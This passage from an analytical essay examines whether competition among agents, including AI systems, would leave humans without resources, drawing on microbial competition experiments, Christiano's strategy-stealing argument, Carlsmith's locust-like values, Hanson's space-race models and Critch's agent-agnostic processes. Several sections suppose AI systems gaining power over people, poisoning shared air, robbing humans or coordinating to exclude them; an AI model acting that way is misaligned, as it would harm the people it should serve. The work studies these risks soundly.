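The population grows when the nutrient concentration is above R* and shrinks when it is below. (If m is no greater than D, the cells wash out however rich the solution is.) If two species share the vessel, the one with the lower R* keeps growing until it has reduced the nutrient to its own R*, where the other species loses cells faster than it makes them and so dies out. Hsu, Hubbell and Waltman proved in 1977 that in this model the species with the lowest R* excludes all the rest, whatever their starting numbers. The ecologist David Tilman later extended the reasoning to lakes and grasslands.

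Suppose species A has m = 1 and K = 1, and species B has m = 0.5 and K = 0.2. A can grow twice as fast as B when food is plentiful, but B grows faster when food is scarce.

| Loss rate D (per hour) | R* of A | R* of B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.13 | B |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.80 | A |

At the lower loss rate, B draws the nutrient down to 0.13. At that level A grows at about 0.12 an hour but loses 0.2, so its numbers halve roughly every eight hours. At the higher loss rate, cells have to grow fast to replace those that wash out, and A leaves too little nutrient for B to do so. The winner switches from B to A when the loss rate passes 0.375. Neither fast growth nor frugality is therefore best in general, but harsh conditions with heavy losses favour the fast grower.

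The winner also consumes the most in total. If the fresh solution contains 10 units of nutrient, the population consumes D(10 − R*) units an hour. At the lower loss rate, B would consume 1.97 units an hour and A 1.95. At the higher rate, A would consume 3.73 and B 3.68. The frugal species can therefore consume more in total, because it leaves less nutrient behind, so DeLong's result can be true even in experiments where the frugal species wins.

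The two principles can still disagree when the scarce resource is not the source of energy. In *The R∗ rule and energy flux in a plant-nutrient ecosystem*, Ju and DeAngelis (2008) compare them and note that simple models favour the R* rule. On nitrogen-poor soil, for example, the plant that can survive on the least nitrogen should win, even if its rival would have caught more sunlight.

Hansen and Hubbell tested the rule on bacteria in 1980. They used strains that could not make tryptophan, an amino acid, and so depended on the amount in the solution. They measured how each strain grew alone, calculated its R*, and then grew the strains in pairs. In the first pair, the gut bacterium *E. coli* had a slightly lower top growth rate than *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, but its R* was about 90 times lower, and it won. The strains in the second pair responded to scarcity in much the same way but had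 different top growth rates, and the faster one won because its R* was lower. In the third test, a small dose of antibiotic slowed one strain until both had almost the same R*, and the two coexisted for as long as the experiment ran.

The rule has also worked for algae, though not perfectly. *Competition and nutrient kinetics along a temperature gradient* describes competition between *Asterionella* and *Synedra*, two species that both need silicate. Measurements on each species correctly predicted that *Asterionella* would win below 20 °C and *Synedra* above it. At 20 °C the measurements showed no significant difference between the species, but *Synedra* won from every starting mixture.

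Other plankton, which the AI researcher Beren Millidge also uses as an example in his writing on competition, fit the model less well. In the model, the loss rate at which the winner changes does not depend on how concentrated the nutrients are. In *Effects of Ammonium Concentration and Dilution on the Competition*, Miyazaki, Takeya and colleagues grew a cyanobacterium with a green alga and found that this rate changed with the ammonium concentration. Living cells evidently affect each other in ways other than consuming the same nutrients.

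### Speed and yield

The formula for R* has no term for yield, the amount of new living matter an organism makes from each unit of food. Yield determines how many cells the winner ends up with, but it affects which organism wins only through the growth rate. Selection may therefore favour an organism that wastes food if doing so makes it grow faster.

Thomas Pfeiffer, Stefan Schuster and Sebastian Bonhoeffer explained in 2001 why natural selection often favours heavy resource use. Cells store energy from sugar in the carrier molecule ATP. If a reaction stored all of the sugar's free energy, none would be left to drive the reaction, and it would not proceed. Releasing some of the energy as heat makes the reaction go faster. Yeast can ferment sugar quickly into alcohol and get two molecules of ATP from each molecule of glucose, or it can use oxygen to break the sugar down completely and get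 many more. The second route, respiration, has limited capacity, so a cell that takes in sugar very fast has to ferment much of it.

A fast yeast cell might take in 10 units of sugar an hour and build 2 units of new cell from them, while a slow cell takes in 3 units and builds 1.5. A flask with 1,000 units of sugar would produce 200 units of fast cells or 500 of slow ones. But if both types share the flask, the fast cells multiply more quickly and can eat any sugar the slow cells leave uneaten. The flask then ends up with less yeast than the slow cells would have made alone. Biologists call this a tragedy of the commons, in which each user gains by taking more but the group as a whole loses.

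If each type has its own sealed flask with 500 units of sugar, the result reverses. The slow cells make 250 units and the fast ones 100. A private store protects efficient users because whatever they save stays available to them. For example, only the embryo in a seed can use the starch stored there, so an embryo that burned it wastefully would only stunt itself.

Spatial structure can have a similar effect. Sugar spreads slowly through a dense colony, and an efficient cell's neighbours are mostly its relatives, so the sugar it saves mostly feeds them. Pfeiffer, Schuster and Bonhoeffer suggested that this advantage may have helped cells start living in groups, a step towards multicellular life.

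Scarcity can also favour efficiency, even in a well-stirred flask. When there is so little sugar that both types take in only 1 unit an hour, the fast cell builds 0.2 units from it and the slow cell 0.5. The efficient cell now grows faster as well, and can persist on less. Waste therefore pays best when a shared resource is plentiful, and it makes the plenty end sooner. (Some microbes live on reactions that release barely any energy. There, giving up more heat can be the only way to keep the reaction moving, and selection can favour waste even though energy is scarce.)

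MacLean and Gudelj (2006), in *Resource competition and social conflict in experimental populations of yeast*, tested this with two strains that were genetically alike except for how they processed glucose. The "cheater" used it fast and inefficiently, while the "cooperator" used it slowly and efficiently. In some environments one strain drove out the other, and in others the two coexisted, depending on how the environment varied in space and over time. MacLean and Gudelj traced both outcomes to the partly processed products of glucose. When a cell takes in glucose faster than it can fully process it, these products build up inside the cell or leak out, which reduces the benefit of speed.

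A later experiment complicates the moral labels by showing that cheats can benefit the group. *A Mixture of “Cheats” and “Co-Operators” Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit* (MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues, 2010) studied yeast in which cooperators released an enzyme that breaks table sugar into simpler sugars, and cheats ate those sugars without making the enzyme. The whole population did best when it contained both. In the paper's mathematical model, this is partly because yeast uses sugar inefficiently when it is plentiful. Cooperators cannot sense how much enzyme is needed, so on their own they produce too much simple sugar and waste it. Having some cheats in the population reduces the excess. The result also depends on cooperators getting more of the sugar than cheats do, which happens when the cells are not thoroughly mixed.

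### Niches and rare types

Lakes contain many more species of algae than scarce nutrients, although the R* rule alone would predict about equal numbers. One reason is frequency-dependent selection, in which the success of a type depends on how common it is.

Suppose an island produces 900 large seeds and 900 small ones a day, and each bird can eat only one size. If 90 birds eat large seeds and 10 eat small ones, a large-seed bird gets 10 seeds a day and a small-seed bird gets 90. The small-seed birds each raise more chicks, and their share grows until the two types are equally common. If the large-seed birds became rare, they would have the advantage instead, so neither type can eliminate the other.

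Waste can create new niches too. In 1994 Frank Rosenzweig and colleagues reported that several types of *E. coli* had evolved from a single ancestor and persisted side by side in a vessel where glucose was the only food supplied. One type took up glucose especially well but released acetate, and another lived partly on that acetate. The second type could not replace the first without losing part of its own food supply.

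Such differences limit how far one winner can spread, but they do not reduce the total taken. On the island, large-seed birds alone would leave 900 seeds a day uneaten, while the two types together leave none. DeLong and Vasseur argue that species which coexist by specialising generally take up more of a resource in total than either would alone.

A changing environment also keeps alive some species that would otherwise be outcompeted. *Nutrient levels and trade-offs control diversity in a serial dilution ecosystem* (2019) models microbes that get worse at using one nutrient as they get better at using another. An unlimited number of species can coexist if the nutrients arrive steadily. If they arrive in large batches, an "early-bird" effect changes the level of diversity, because species that start fast on one nutrient build up numbers before the rest have begun growing. Narla, Hwa and Murugan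 (2025), in *Dynamic coexistence driven by physiological transitions in microbial communities*, add that fast-growing microbes often change their surroundings so much that they can't keep growing, and other species better suited to the new conditions then grow instead.

Uniform conditions remove much of this protection. *Resource use patterns predict long-term outcomes of plant competition* (2007) reports on pairs of plant species grown in uniform soil with regular water, few grazing animals and little disturbance. Only a few pairs coexisted. Natural grassland keeps more species partly because it is patchy and animals trample and eat it.

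### What remains for a third party

The winner's thrift in using a resource does not help a third species that needs it, because that species depends on how much the winner leaves. In the chemostat at a loss rate of 0.2, a species C that needs a nutrient level of at least 0.5 would thrive alone. It dies out alongside A, which leaves 0.25, and dies out faster alongside the more frugal B, which leaves only 0.13.

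Taillefumier and colleagues reach the same conclusion for whole communities in *Microbial consortia at steady supply*. In their models, different microbes come to coexist in a consortium that divides up the work of using the available nutrients and produces the greatest possible mass of microbes. The consortium also depletes the nutrients so far that no outside microbe can get established. Cooperation among resource users therefore need not help outsiders.

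A richer supply would not help C either, because R* depends on K, m and D, but not on how much nutrient flows in. If an experimenter made the solution ten times stronger, the winner would become about ten times more numerous and still reduce the nutrient to 0.13.

Groundwater gives a rough human parallel. Suppose a village has wells 10 metres deep, and the farms around it have pumps that reach 50 metres. The farms may irrigate efficiently, but if they use every litre saved to water new fields, the water table can still sink to 40 metres. The village wells then run dry, even though nobody wasted water. Productive farming has taken land from many wild species in much the same way.

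Premise 2 is therefore right about competitors that do not plan, if "capture more" means that a whole population takes more of the resource that limits its growth, and not that the hungriest or most wasteful individual always wins. This correction slightly strengthens the argument about human survival, since an economy of efficient machines could leave as few resources for humans as an economy of wasteful ones.

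The winner does leave plenty of a resource unused when something else limits its growth first. In much of the Southern Ocean, nitrate stays in the surface water all year because the algae run short of iron. When researchers scattered iron from ships, the algae bloomed and lowered the nitrate level. Such a limit, like the one gas exchange sets on photosynthesis, stops protecting third parties once somebody removes it.

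A third party can also survive if it can use something the winner cannot, if it has a private store, or if something outside the competition limits the winner. In the 1960s the ecologist Robert Paine removed the starfish from a stretch of rocky shore in Washington State and left a neighbouring stretch alone. The starfish had been eating mussels, the strongest competitors for space on the rock. Without the starfish, mussels and barnacles crowded out other animals and seaweeds, and the number of species Paine was tracking fell from 15 to 8. The other species survived where the starfish remained, although none could have held its place against the mussels.

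## Whether planning agents can compete without giving up their values

Unlike yeast cells, people, companies and AI systems can plan. An agent that expects a contest can gather resources as greedily as its rivals and later spend its share on whatever it cares about. If that works, premise 2 is less alarming, because the competitors that capture the most could still have goals besides capturing more, and some might want people to live.

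### The strategy-stealing assumption

Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) applies this idea to competition between people and AI. The name comes from the mathematics of games. In noughts and crosses, an extra mark on the board never hurts its owner. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could then make any opening move, pretend to be the second player and follow the same strategy. Both would win, which is impossible, so no such strategy exists. The proof shows only that the first player has some strategy at least as good as the second player's, which doesn't mean the first player should copy the second player's moves.

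The version for AI has four steps.

1. An AI with bad values has some plan for gaining influence over the future, perhaps through research, investment or weapons.
2. People with similar resources, and with AI helpers that are just as capable, can follow a corresponding plan.
3. The influence they gain is flexible. A power station can serve any purpose, so its owners can decide later what to use it for.
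4. Each side therefore keeps roughly the share of influence it started with, and eventually spends it on its own values.

On this reasoning, an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips and a charity whose only goal was to build hospitals would behave alike for a long time, because both would start by building power stations. If people began with 90 per cent of the world's resources, they could expect to end up with about 90 per cent of the influence.

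The second step assumes that an AI can obey people without becoming less effective. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, doubted this in an exchange with Christiano. He argued that a user may veto a subtle plan because she doesn't understand it, while a rival AI that answers to nobody carries out a similar one. Christiano replied that the user could give broad instructions, such as to gain influence that she can direct later, and that her AI would know as much as the rival about which resources matter. He added that the assumption could also fail if people hand their resources to a badly designed AI because it seems a good idea at the time.

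Two sides with equal options may also get unequal results if they fear different outcomes, as a small game devised in reply to Christiano shows. Side A values its own victory at 3, B's victory at 2 and mutual destruction at 0. Side B values its own victory at 3 and everything else at 0. A moves first and can attack, wait or surrender. An attack gives the attacker a 60 per cent chance of winning and a 40 per cent chance of destroying both sides. If A waits, B gets the same three options, and if both wait, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning.

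B would attack if it got the chance, because attacking is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to B and waiting is worth only 1.5. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to A. Attacking is worth 1.8 to A and surrendering is worth 2, so A surrenders and B wins without a fight. The proof from noughts and crosses doesn't apply, because here both sides can lose.

If B's victory would itself kill everyone on side A, A would value it at 0 and would do better to attack. The game is therefore a better explanation of how people might give up control to avoid a catastrophe than of how they might die out.

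### Human labour, human values and good values

In a talk in San Francisco in July 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separated three questions that people often treat as one. The first is whether human labour can compete with advanced AI. He thinks that in the long run it can't, because machines would eventually do almost any job more cheaply. A future that relied on human work would therefore need severe limits on competition.

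Human values might survive competition even if human workers can't compete. When a mother hires a guard for her children, the guard's labour serves her values. AI systems could likewise earn money and fight wars on behalf of people who do neither. This requires AI that reliably pursues its owners' goals, and building it may take extra time or money, which researchers call an alignment tax.

Carlsmith then supposes that the tax is zero and asks whether *good* values can compete. They might be a handicap themselves. For example, an AI that faithfully serves an honest owner can't tell a profitable lie. Carlsmith thinks this concern is the cleanest way to express what remains frightening about gradual disempowerment even if every AI does what its owner wants.

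Carlsmith also distinguishes such handicaps from losses that every party would want to avoid. Suppose two countries each spend a tenth of their income on weapons, only because the other does. Both would be better off if both spent a fiftieth. Strategy stealing works here, since neither country loses ground to the other, but they end up with equal shares of a smaller total. An enforceable treaty would help both, and he is fairly hopeful that better technology will make such treaties easier. When good values are a handicap, however, the agents that hold them lose ground even if nobody wastes anything, and the winner has no reason to sign a treaty.

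### Locust-like values

Carlsmith's main example of a rival with an advantage is an agent with locust-like values, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. On reaching a new galaxy, it might burn nearly all of it to travel 1 per cent faster to the next. A paperclip maker would hate to do this, because it wants the galaxy's matter for paperclips, and it could agree with its rivals to all slow down. The locust-like agent would refuse, because it values the burning itself. Anyone who tried to persuade it with a bribe would have to give it resources, which would help it grow.

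Carlsmith admits that he chose the opponent to be as difficult as possible. It would be surprising if an agent with good values could match every conceivable rival, and perhaps nobody will ever build this one. But he thinks competition pushes agents somewhat towards becoming like it. Money and power are useful for almost any goal, and an agent that comes to want them for their own sake may gain an edge. Carlsmith also notes that agents can't be ranked on a single scale of competitiveness, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land.

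Carlsmith lists several other possible handicaps. Some agents refuse to lie or steal. The most effective strategy may involve tyranny or suffering, which would deter only agents that object to them. Some values may be easier to spread by persuasion than others. An agent that never stops to reflect can act sooner, even if it makes mistakes by its own standards. Carlsmith thinks the century or so of evidence that free societies outcompete dictatorships, which people sometimes cite in reply, covers few of the political systems that advanced technology might make possible.

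The handicap most relevant to human survival is the need to protect frail bodies. Strategy stealing works by postponing spending on what an agent values, but people can't postpone eating. How much this matters depends on the share of growth spent on keeping people alive. Suppose a machine economy doubles every year when its owners reinvest everything. If they instead spent 0.1 per cent of each year's growth on keeping people alive, after 30 years their economy would be about 1.5 per cent smaller than that of a rival that reinvested everything. If they spent 10 per cent, it would be only about a fifth as large as the rival's. Ordinary luck and mistakes could easily outweigh the smaller loss, but the larger one could decide the contest.

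An opponent can also threaten people's frail bodies. A machine that doesn't breathe could poison the air, or threaten to, at little risk to itself. People couldn't copy that strategy even if they were willing to, because they need to breathe.

### Burning the Cosmic Commons

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson modelled a race to colonise space in which selection favours something like locust values. Settlers spread out from one star by sending small craft, which he calls seeds, across nearly empty space to "oases" such as other stars. The first seed to land at an oasis keeps it, grows a colony there and launches more seeds. Dust and breakdowns destroy many seeds in flight.

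The settlers begin with varied values and pass them on to their descendants. Suppose those at the frontier can keep up with it and still increase in number. Some of them could then launch a little earlier or fly a little farther, accept heavier losses and pull ahead. They would become the new frontier. The process ends when the frontier moves as fast as it can without its settlers dying out. In symbols, they maximise

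x/T, subject to N/A ≥ 1

Here x is the distance a seed flies, T is the time from one landing to the next, N is the number of seeds a colony launches, and A is the number it must launch for one to survive. At the fastest sustainable speed, N equals A, so on average one of a colony's seeds founds another colony.

Suppose seeds fly at a tenth of the speed of light, and half of those still flying fail every 10 light years. A colony's output grows fastest in its early decades.

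| Years before launch | Seeds launched | Distance at which one survives (light years) | Average speed (share of light speed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 10 | 8.3% |
| 50 | 16 | 40 | 8.9% |
| 100 | 64 | 60 | 8.6% |

The colonies that wait 50 years win the race. Suppose some settlers also wait 50 years but spend half their output on music and medicine. They can launch only 8 seeds, so they have to make hops of 30 light years, and their average speed is 8.6 per cent of light speed. Giving up half their output has slowed them by less than 4 per cent. But by the time the leaders have travelled 1,000 light years, these settlers are about 36 light years behind and find that others have taken the best oases.

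In the 1998 model, settlers who fall behind the frontier keep their ancestors' preferences, and they hurry after it and leave few colonists behind. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. The fastest settlers skip any resource that would take too long to yield a return, such as most of a star's light. The model gives another possible reason why astronomers haven't found stars surrounded by light collectors.

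Slower settlers might arrive later and take what remains. Hanson calculates that a second wave from the same origin, moving at 79 per cent of the first wave's speed, would reach about half as much space, because volume grows with the cube of distance (0.79³ is about 0.49).

The result assumes that settlers differ in their values, pass them on reliably and go through many generations. It also assumes that nobody can enforce property rights at the frontier, and that technology has stopped improving, so latecomers can't overtake the leaders with better spacecraft. *Space races*, a paper on settling the universe quickly, questions the assumption of many generations. Hanson's settlers make many short hops, which gives selection a lot of time to work. Settlers who crossed very long distances in a few hops would go through few generations, and might follow different strategies.

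A stronger reply is that patient settlers could race as hard as anyone until they had claimed the last galaxy within reach, and only then turn to music and medicine. A seed needs a huge store of information anyway, so a few extra instructions for this later stage would add almost no weight. If they slowed the seed by one part in a trillion, it would fall behind by a hundredth of a light year over a journey of ten billion light years. The race also has an end, because the expansion of the universe puts distant galaxies permanently out of reach. Hanson has accepted that this plan could work, but he points out that it takes a lot of foresight and self-control.

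### Why defence matters

A patient agent benefits from waiting only if it can keep the resources it has claimed. Suppose two neighbours have 100 units of resources each, and one of them, with locust-like values, uses everything for weapons. If one unit of defence stops ten units of attack, the other neighbour uses 10 units for defence and keeps 90 for its own purposes. If it takes two units of defence to stop one unit of attack, that neighbour would need 200 units and loses everything.

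Hanson (2008), in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, assumes that defence is easier than attack. Even a moderately developed oasis can protect itself with far fewer resources than an invader would need. A racing colony can therefore leave behind a few settlers, who can fill the surrounding region and hold it indefinitely, without slowing down much. Selection acts only weakly against leaving people behind, so the values of those who stay could be almost anything. The regions behind the frontier become "lively and full" instead of empty. Hanson offers this as a baseline, and gives at least a 5 per cent chance that his assumptions will fit at least 5 per cent of our descendants in a million years.

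Nobody knows whether defence would have the advantage in space. Distance favours the defender, because an attacker has to carry everything across it. But the most productive structures might be enormous and unable to dodge. An attacker who wanted only to remove a rival could also destroy a star system without capturing it. One reader of Carlsmith's talk put the chance that defence has the advantage at about 80 per cent. Carlsmith is surprised by how confidently people hold this view.

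On Earth, people can't rely on distance for protection. They share one atmosphere and one water cycle with any machines on the planet, and polluting a river is much easier than conquering the town that drinks from it. Even if defence were easy across interstellar distances, people could still find it hard to defend their habitat against an AI-run economy on the same planet.

### Whether values and competition will decouple

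Strategy stealing is part of a wider debate about whether values and competition will decouple, meaning that competition will stop affecting which values survive. Competition has had a large effect so far, since evolution and rivalry between societies shaped what people want. Those who expect decoupling argue that any sufficiently capable agent can adopt the winning strategy, whatever its goals. Software can also copy itself almost perfectly by comparing several copies and correcting errors. Whoever held the resources when decoupling happened would decide the long-run future.

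The main objection is that agents must build better successors to keep up, not just copy themselves. An agent that cares about its values must check that each new design still shares them, while a rival that accepts any powerful successor can skip the check. Britain's American colonies, for example, rebelled but still spread its language and much of its law across a continent. Britain might have had less influence if it had founded only colonies it was sure of controlling.

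The resources lost to checking add up over generations. If checking takes 10 per cent of a lineage's resources each time, the lineage has 59 per cent as much as a rival that doesn't check after five generations, and about 0.5 per cent as much after fifty. But taking no care at all also fails, because an agent whose successors share nothing with it has passed nothing on. Selection should therefore favour some intermediate degree of care, and values would keep changing.

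How much agents' values change depends mostly on how fast AI designs change. Once technology has matured, agents can reuse a design they have already checked, and copying it takes few resources. Values are most at risk while each generation of AI differs a lot from the last. Checking whether a new design keeps the old values is especially difficult with present-day systems, because they don't store their goals in a separate part that an engineer could carry over unchanged. Strategy stealing is therefore least reliable during the transition to an AI-run economy, when people would need it most. Decoupling after the transition would protect people only if agents that cared about them still held enough resources.

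### Cooperation as a product of competition

In a talk in San Diego in December 2025, Millidge disputed many writers' fear that harsh competition would strip away everything except the drive to compete. He argued that harsh competition produced human beings. A group whose members help each other can beat individuals who fight among themselves, so evolution favoured affection, loyalty and anger at cheats. Cultures then turned these drives into ideas such as duty and justice. Many other animals show similar drives, so Millidge thinks competing AI systems might develop something like them too. He also argues that frequency-dependent selection, which favours rare types, makes it hard for one competitor to replace all the others.

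He says cooperation needs certain conditions. Agents must have roughly equal power, so that a coalition can restrain any one of them, and they must gain from dealing with each other. They need to communicate well, meet repeatedly, remember who cheated and be able to punish the cheaters. Less obviously, they must not always be able to calculate the best moment to cheat, because a rule such as "do not steal" is a shortcut for minds that can't do that calculation.

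AI systems might meet most of these conditions among themselves. Millidge thinks they could cooperate better than people do, since they could exchange thoughts directly and inspect each other's code. Some might even merge.

People living beside far stronger AIs would meet fewer of the conditions. They would need other AIs to punish an AI that cheated them. They would have less to trade once machines did nearly all the work, and they would communicate slowly. An AI couldn't read a person's mind as easily as another program's code, so it would have less reason to trust people. A much cleverer AI would also have less need for a general rule against theft, and might work out that it could rob people and lose nothing.

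Millidge points out that the strongest party may still be weaker than all the others combined. If two AI factions were almost evenly matched, even a weak human party could decide which one prevailed, so both would have a reason to seek its support. This would protect humans only while the factions stayed closely matched.

One commenter on the talk asked whether competition had produced goodness only among humans of similar power, and pointed to what humans have done to other species. The record supports the objection. Yinon Bar-On and colleagues estimated in 2018 that the world's livestock outweigh its wild mammals by more than ten to one. People achieved this by cooperating on a scale no other mammal has matched, and their cooperation didn't include the wild mammals. Millidge had already accepted in the same discussion that cooperation between AIs need not include humans.

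The comparison isn't exact, because people are designing AI, whereas wild animals had no part in designing people. Millidge therefore suggests building as many well-aligned AIs as possible, with values that overlap even if they aren't identical. These AIs would have good reason to band together against any AI that threatened the others. People would then depend less on their own bargaining power and more on the values of the AIs in the coalition. He also hopes that brain implants will let people take part in it directly. But if the aligned AIs had the handicaps that Carlsmith describes, they would have to be numerous or strong enough to make up for them.

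### Limits on competition and their costs

Carlsmith's remedy for rivals with an inherent advantage is to stop them from arising or from growing strong enough to matter. Rules might ban the creation of agents with locust-like values, or limit space settlement, reproduction, military build-up or technological progress. Timing matters because, in Hanson's model, the centre can overrun defectors only while it is still growing or innovating quickly. Once enough varied settlers are far enough away, the centre's threats and rewards no longer reach them.

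Carlsmith finds these measures frightening too. He compares them to the Greek myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that one of them would overthrow him. People who support strong central control usually imagine their favourite version of it, but they may get a tyranny, or a stagnant monopoly that suppresses anyone with a better idea. He also doubts that a world of power-seeking agents would be worthless, since the agents would have to be intelligent and might be conscious, though any value in such a world wouldn't keep humans alive.

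On balance, he thinks the best futures require restraining competition a good deal, at least against locust-like values, despite the risks. He is less sure that this is possible. The restraint would have to last through changes that nobody foresaw, while leaving room for people to learn and change their minds. It would also have to limit competition inside whatever body imposed it, where departments compete for budgets and officials for promotion. People who want power for its own sake may have an advantage there too.

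## What it means for no agent to be in control

Premise 3 is that no agent or coalition can hold back the total amount of matter and free energy that competitors use. People who say that nobody is in control of the economy, or of AI, can mean four different things:

1. Nobody intends the outcome.
2. Nobody can change it alone.
3. No available coalition can change it.
4. Nobody understands it well enough to try.

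In December 1952, fog trapped coal smoke over London for five days, and at least 4,000 people died. Nobody lit a fire to cause this, and no household could have prevented it by not burning coal. But Parliament could act, and in 1956 it passed the Clean Air Act, which let councils ban smoky fuels.

Manufacturers began putting gases called CFCs in refrigerators in about 1930. Governments could have limited CFCs at any time, but they didn't know of any reason to until 1974, when chemists worked out that the gases destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed on a treaty in 1987.

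Stone Age people could not have formed a coalition to stop the spread of farming, even if they had all wanted to, because they were scattered across several continents and had no means of agreeing. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Guive Assadi points out that a hectare of crops feeds more people than a hectare of forest. Farmers therefore outnumbered hunter-gatherers and tended to win when they fought over land. The hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves, although early farmers were worse fed and more often ill.

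Premise 3 holds only if no coalition could control the result. It is much easier to show that nobody intends the result, or that one firm's restraint would be useless, but neither is enough to establish the premise. Both were true of London's smoke, which Parliament eventually reduced through legislation.

### Agent-agnostic processes

Andrew Critch illustrates agent-agnostic processes in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* with a group of people walking to a restaurant. The walk is robust because if something distracts one person, the others keep going and the straggler hurries to catch up. It is agent-agnostic because people change places on the way, whoever is in front chooses the path, and the group arrives no matter who is leading.

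Critch thinks a process like this is usually robust because of a control loop, a feedback that corrects departures from the usual course. A simple example is a thermostat, which switches the heating on when the room is cold. On the walk, the straggler sees that she has fallen behind the group and walks faster.

In a market, the gap is in profits. Suppose two firms start out the same size and reinvest what they earn. One lets software make its decisions and grows by 8 per cent a year, while the other keeps its managers and grows by 5 per cent. After 25 years the automated firm is twice as large, so most of the business is automated even if the second firm never changes its methods. If the second firm's owners copy their rival, automation spreads faster. This is why Critch's different versions of the production web story all end the same way.

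Making one AI system safe or shutting down one company may achieve little, because another would take over its role. Similarly, it may be easier to keep a friend away from a restaurant by persuading her whole group to eat elsewhere than by persuading her alone. Critch recommends working on both the agents and the process. Designers could give AI systems strong preferences against pushing people aside, and new rules could reduce the pressure to compete. He acknowledges that nobody has yet worked out how much pressure would be tolerable.

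The idea also applies outside markets. In another of his stories, two countries each build a system to detect attacks and set it to retaliate with everything they have. One system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. If the countries instead put officers in charge, with orders to retaliate whenever the system reports an attack, different agents would start the war, but it would kill just as many people. The danger comes from both countries' policy of deterring threats with threats.

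A process may still be stoppable even if its agents can be swapped. The walk would end if the restaurant were closed, or if the group agreed to go home. Critch says that some agent-agnostic processes are good, and he supports a proposal for companies to compete at supplying AI regulation. His concept therefore covers outcomes that nobody can change alone, but leaves open whether a coalition could change them. In his stories, coalitions fail because governments act late. By the time they want to shut the automated companies down, this would take a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them.

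His fastest story suggests that the machines might not have this problem. Three automated organisations are racing to cover the Earth with factories, and they avoid a war by agreeing to divide the planet and the space above it into three sectors. If they can agree on that, they could presumably also agree to limit their total use of resources. They have no reason to, because the shortage harms only people. Premise 3 might therefore be true of every coalition that wants to protect people, but false of a coalition of these machines, which could protect them.

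### Moloch and the singleton

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander wrote about a similar problem in his 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch*. Critch summarises its central question as "if everyone hates the current system, who perpetuates it?" Alexander's answer is Moloch, an ancient god to whom parents were said to sacrifice their children. He uses the name as a metaphor for competition that makes people sacrifice things they value to keep up.

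One of his examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms, each of which would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. The waste from each farm costs every farm on the lake $1 a month, so if nobody treats the waste, they all earn nothing. A filter costs $300 a month, and if every farm runs one, they each earn $700. But a farmer who switches his filter off saves $300 and loses only $1.

All the fish farmers on Alexander's lake would be better off if filters were compulsory, so they already have a coalition with a common interest and lack only enforcement. In the production web story, people are content until it is too late, so a treaty may be harder to reach.

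Alexander lists four things that keep competition from destroying everything else: spare resources, physical limits, the need to please customers or voters, and coordination. Physical limits, for example, force even a ruthless employer to let workers sleep, but machines don't need sleep. He expects technology to weaken the first three, though it might strengthen coordination. He hopes that people will build a superintelligence that shares their values and has enough power to end such competition everywhere.

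A machine like that would be one form of Bostrom's singleton. *What Is a Singleton?* (2006) also includes a democratic world government, a world dictatorship, and even a set of effectively enforced global norms. A singleton could limit the total, but it might choose not to. If it wanted factories more than people, it could use up the land and water on purpose, even with no competitor forcing it to.

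### Three ways to end competitive pressure

Assadi defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. He argues that a world government, strong coordination between many parties or a strong advantage for defenders could each prevent it, but he doubts that people can count on any of them.

He uses "world government" to mean a body with a monopoly on legitimate force across all of human civilisation. Political units have grown from bands of hunter-gatherers to empires and superpowers, so a single government might be the next step. But no state has ever ruled the whole world, and one that lasted a million years would still cover only a small part of the time the Earth can support life. Countries might hand over power voluntarily, but today's international bodies have little power to compel anyone. The International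 Atomic Energy Agency, for example, can refuse to help with civilian nuclear power in a country that seems to be building a bomb, but it cannot use force against that country.

One country might also conquer the rest after a burst of growth. Assadi notes that the industrial revolution took Britain from about 1 per cent of world output to about 15 per cent, and suggests that a similar acceleration could take a country from 15 per cent to 95. That last figure is too high, because Britain's output grew about 17-fold relative to everyone else's, and the same growth would take the country only to about 76 per cent. A country with a quarter of the world's output and some nuclear weapons might still be impossible to conquer. Several countries could also speed up together, which would leave the balance between them much as it was.

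Coordination can work without a government. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences and divided their waters into numbered places far enough apart that boats didn't interfere with each other. They drew lots for starting places, and each boat moved along one place every day. The fishers did all the monitoring themselves, since anyone who stayed too long in a good place would meet the boat whose turn it was.

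Agreements between powerful rivals face two further obstacles. One is secrecy, since a country may be unable to prove its strength without weakening itself. If the United States revealed enough about its nuclear forces to prove they could survive a first strike, an enemy might learn how to destroy them. The other is commitment. Suppose two countries agree that one has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war over some territory. They could divide the land 60 to 40 and avoid the fighting. But the country with the larger share would then be stronger and could demand more later, so the weaker country may prefer to fight now.

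Technology might help with both. Countries could deposit large sums that they would lose if they broke a treaty, or jointly build robots to enforce it. But each side would have to trust the shared machines. In 2015, entrants in a programming contest had to write software that appeared to check honestly whether an object was a nuclear warhead but secretly cheated. The winning program could be made to accept an object containing very little nuclear material. A country using it could get credit for dismantling fake warheads.

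Assadi is unconvinced that advanced AI systems could coordinate almost perfectly by showing each other their code, as some writers expect. If those systems resemble today's neural networks, they may understand their own workings no better than people understand their own brains. He also considers two ways that values might converge, but doesn't rely on either. Political opponents might agree more once they had better evidence about which policies work, or moral questions might have right answers that everyone eventually finds.

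A strong defensive advantage would let a group ignore its competitors. Before ships could cross oceans reliably, distance protected hunter-gatherers on remote islands, such as the Andamanese in the Indian Ocean, while farmers displaced those on the continents. Assadi thinks it is unclear whether future technology will give anyone similar protection.

Assadi turns these doubts into a lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future:

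P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

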